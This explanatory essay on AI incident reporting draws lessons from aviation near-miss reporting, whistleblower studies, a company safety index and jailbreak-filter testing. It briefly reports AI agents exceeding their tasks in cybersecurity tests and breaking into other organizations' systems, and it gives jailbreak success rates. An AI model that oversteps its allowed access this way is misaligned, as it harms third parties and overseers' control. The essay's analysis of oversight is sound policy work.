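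Fortune reported that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Other developers can learn from these cases, though several months late. Disclosing an incident can also lead others to assess it. On August 4 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed an incident in its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded its task in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. The institute's tighter controls on internet access are an improvement, although it might have introduced them without publishing anything.

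According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The first question suggests that the Commission did not have a full count, even though the AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents. Some of these incidents may not have met the legal definition. The Commission can at least insist on answers, whereas the Australian government had no AI law to help it do so.

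### How pilots report near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

In 1976 American officials set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report what went wrong to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish them, but it can't use their reports against them except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the person did so unintentionally, reported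 it within ten days, and had no other violation in the previous five years.

Such protections have a large effect on reporting. In 2001, Denmark made reports confidential and shielded the people who filed them from punishment. Its air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Danger in Danish airspace had not risen nearly that much, so controllers must have left most problems unreported until then.

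The effect on crashes is much less certain. Flying became far safer over the following decades, but regulators also required cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are getting too close to the ground, and engines and training improved. NASA warns that the reports it receives can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

Copying aviation's reporting system for AI would require some changes. The aviation system protects individuals who make honest mistakes, but an AI company may take a risk deliberately to release a product sooner. A regulator could waive fines for near misses that a company reports promptly, but still fine it for hiding incidents or knowingly accepting risks. Engineers and outside evaluators could also report to a neutral body, so that the public would not depend entirely on the company's account.

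### A C+ for the best company

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its Summer 2026 index, using 37 indicators and a panel of seven reviewers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, each got a D−. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

The index provides good evidence that safety frameworks are spreading, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller ones. But it concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure that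 connects a crossed threshold to a release decision.

The grades are the reviewers' opinions. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct how Anthropic got a C+. The institute also gives companies credit for endorsing its own call to ban superintelligence. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. They may well be the safest, but answering also gave the reviewers more to credit them for.

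A high grade doesn't show that a company causes less harm. The two companies with the highest grades are the ones whose agents broke into other organizations' systems, perhaps because they have very capable models and search hard for incidents. The panel saw evidence only up to June 3, 2026. OpenAI later delayed one model and withheld another, so its executives can make cautious decisions even though nobody inside the company can force them to, but the public has less protection if they change their minds.

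### Do whistleblowers reveal much?

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure, or had their duties changed as a result.

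Paying whistleblowers made a considerable difference. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee later found that a 2010 law that pays people for tips about securities violations reduced accounting fraud at companies newly exposed to the risk of such tips. California and Illinois protect AI safety staff from retaliation but offer no such reward, so their laws may achieve less than these studies suggest.

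Most of the evidence from AI companies is about obstacles to whistleblowing. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. California's whistleblower protections began only in January 2026, so there has been little time to measure their effect.

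### Filters in tests and in use

Filters are the easiest measure to test, because researchers can attack the same model with and without them. In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers tried 10,000 artificial attacks on a model whose only protection was its training to refuse dangerous requests, and 86% succeeded. Adding filters cut this to 4.4%. The filtered model refused slightly more harmless requests and used about 24% more computing power. In a public challenge the next month, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with a protected model, and four got through all eight levels.

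Independent testing also shows that safeguards have become much harder to bypass, though not impossible. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They eventually found such a way past every system they tested.

It is much harder to tell whether this has prevented any real attack. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that his company has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. This is the most relevant evidence available, but it comes from the company, and nobody can know how many of those attempts would have succeeded without the filters.

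A filter that performs well in tests must also be running when customers use the model. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. ai.rud.is reports that the company then raised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk, though it still rated the risk as low. A routine outside audit might have found the gap much sooner, but better filters would not have fixed it.
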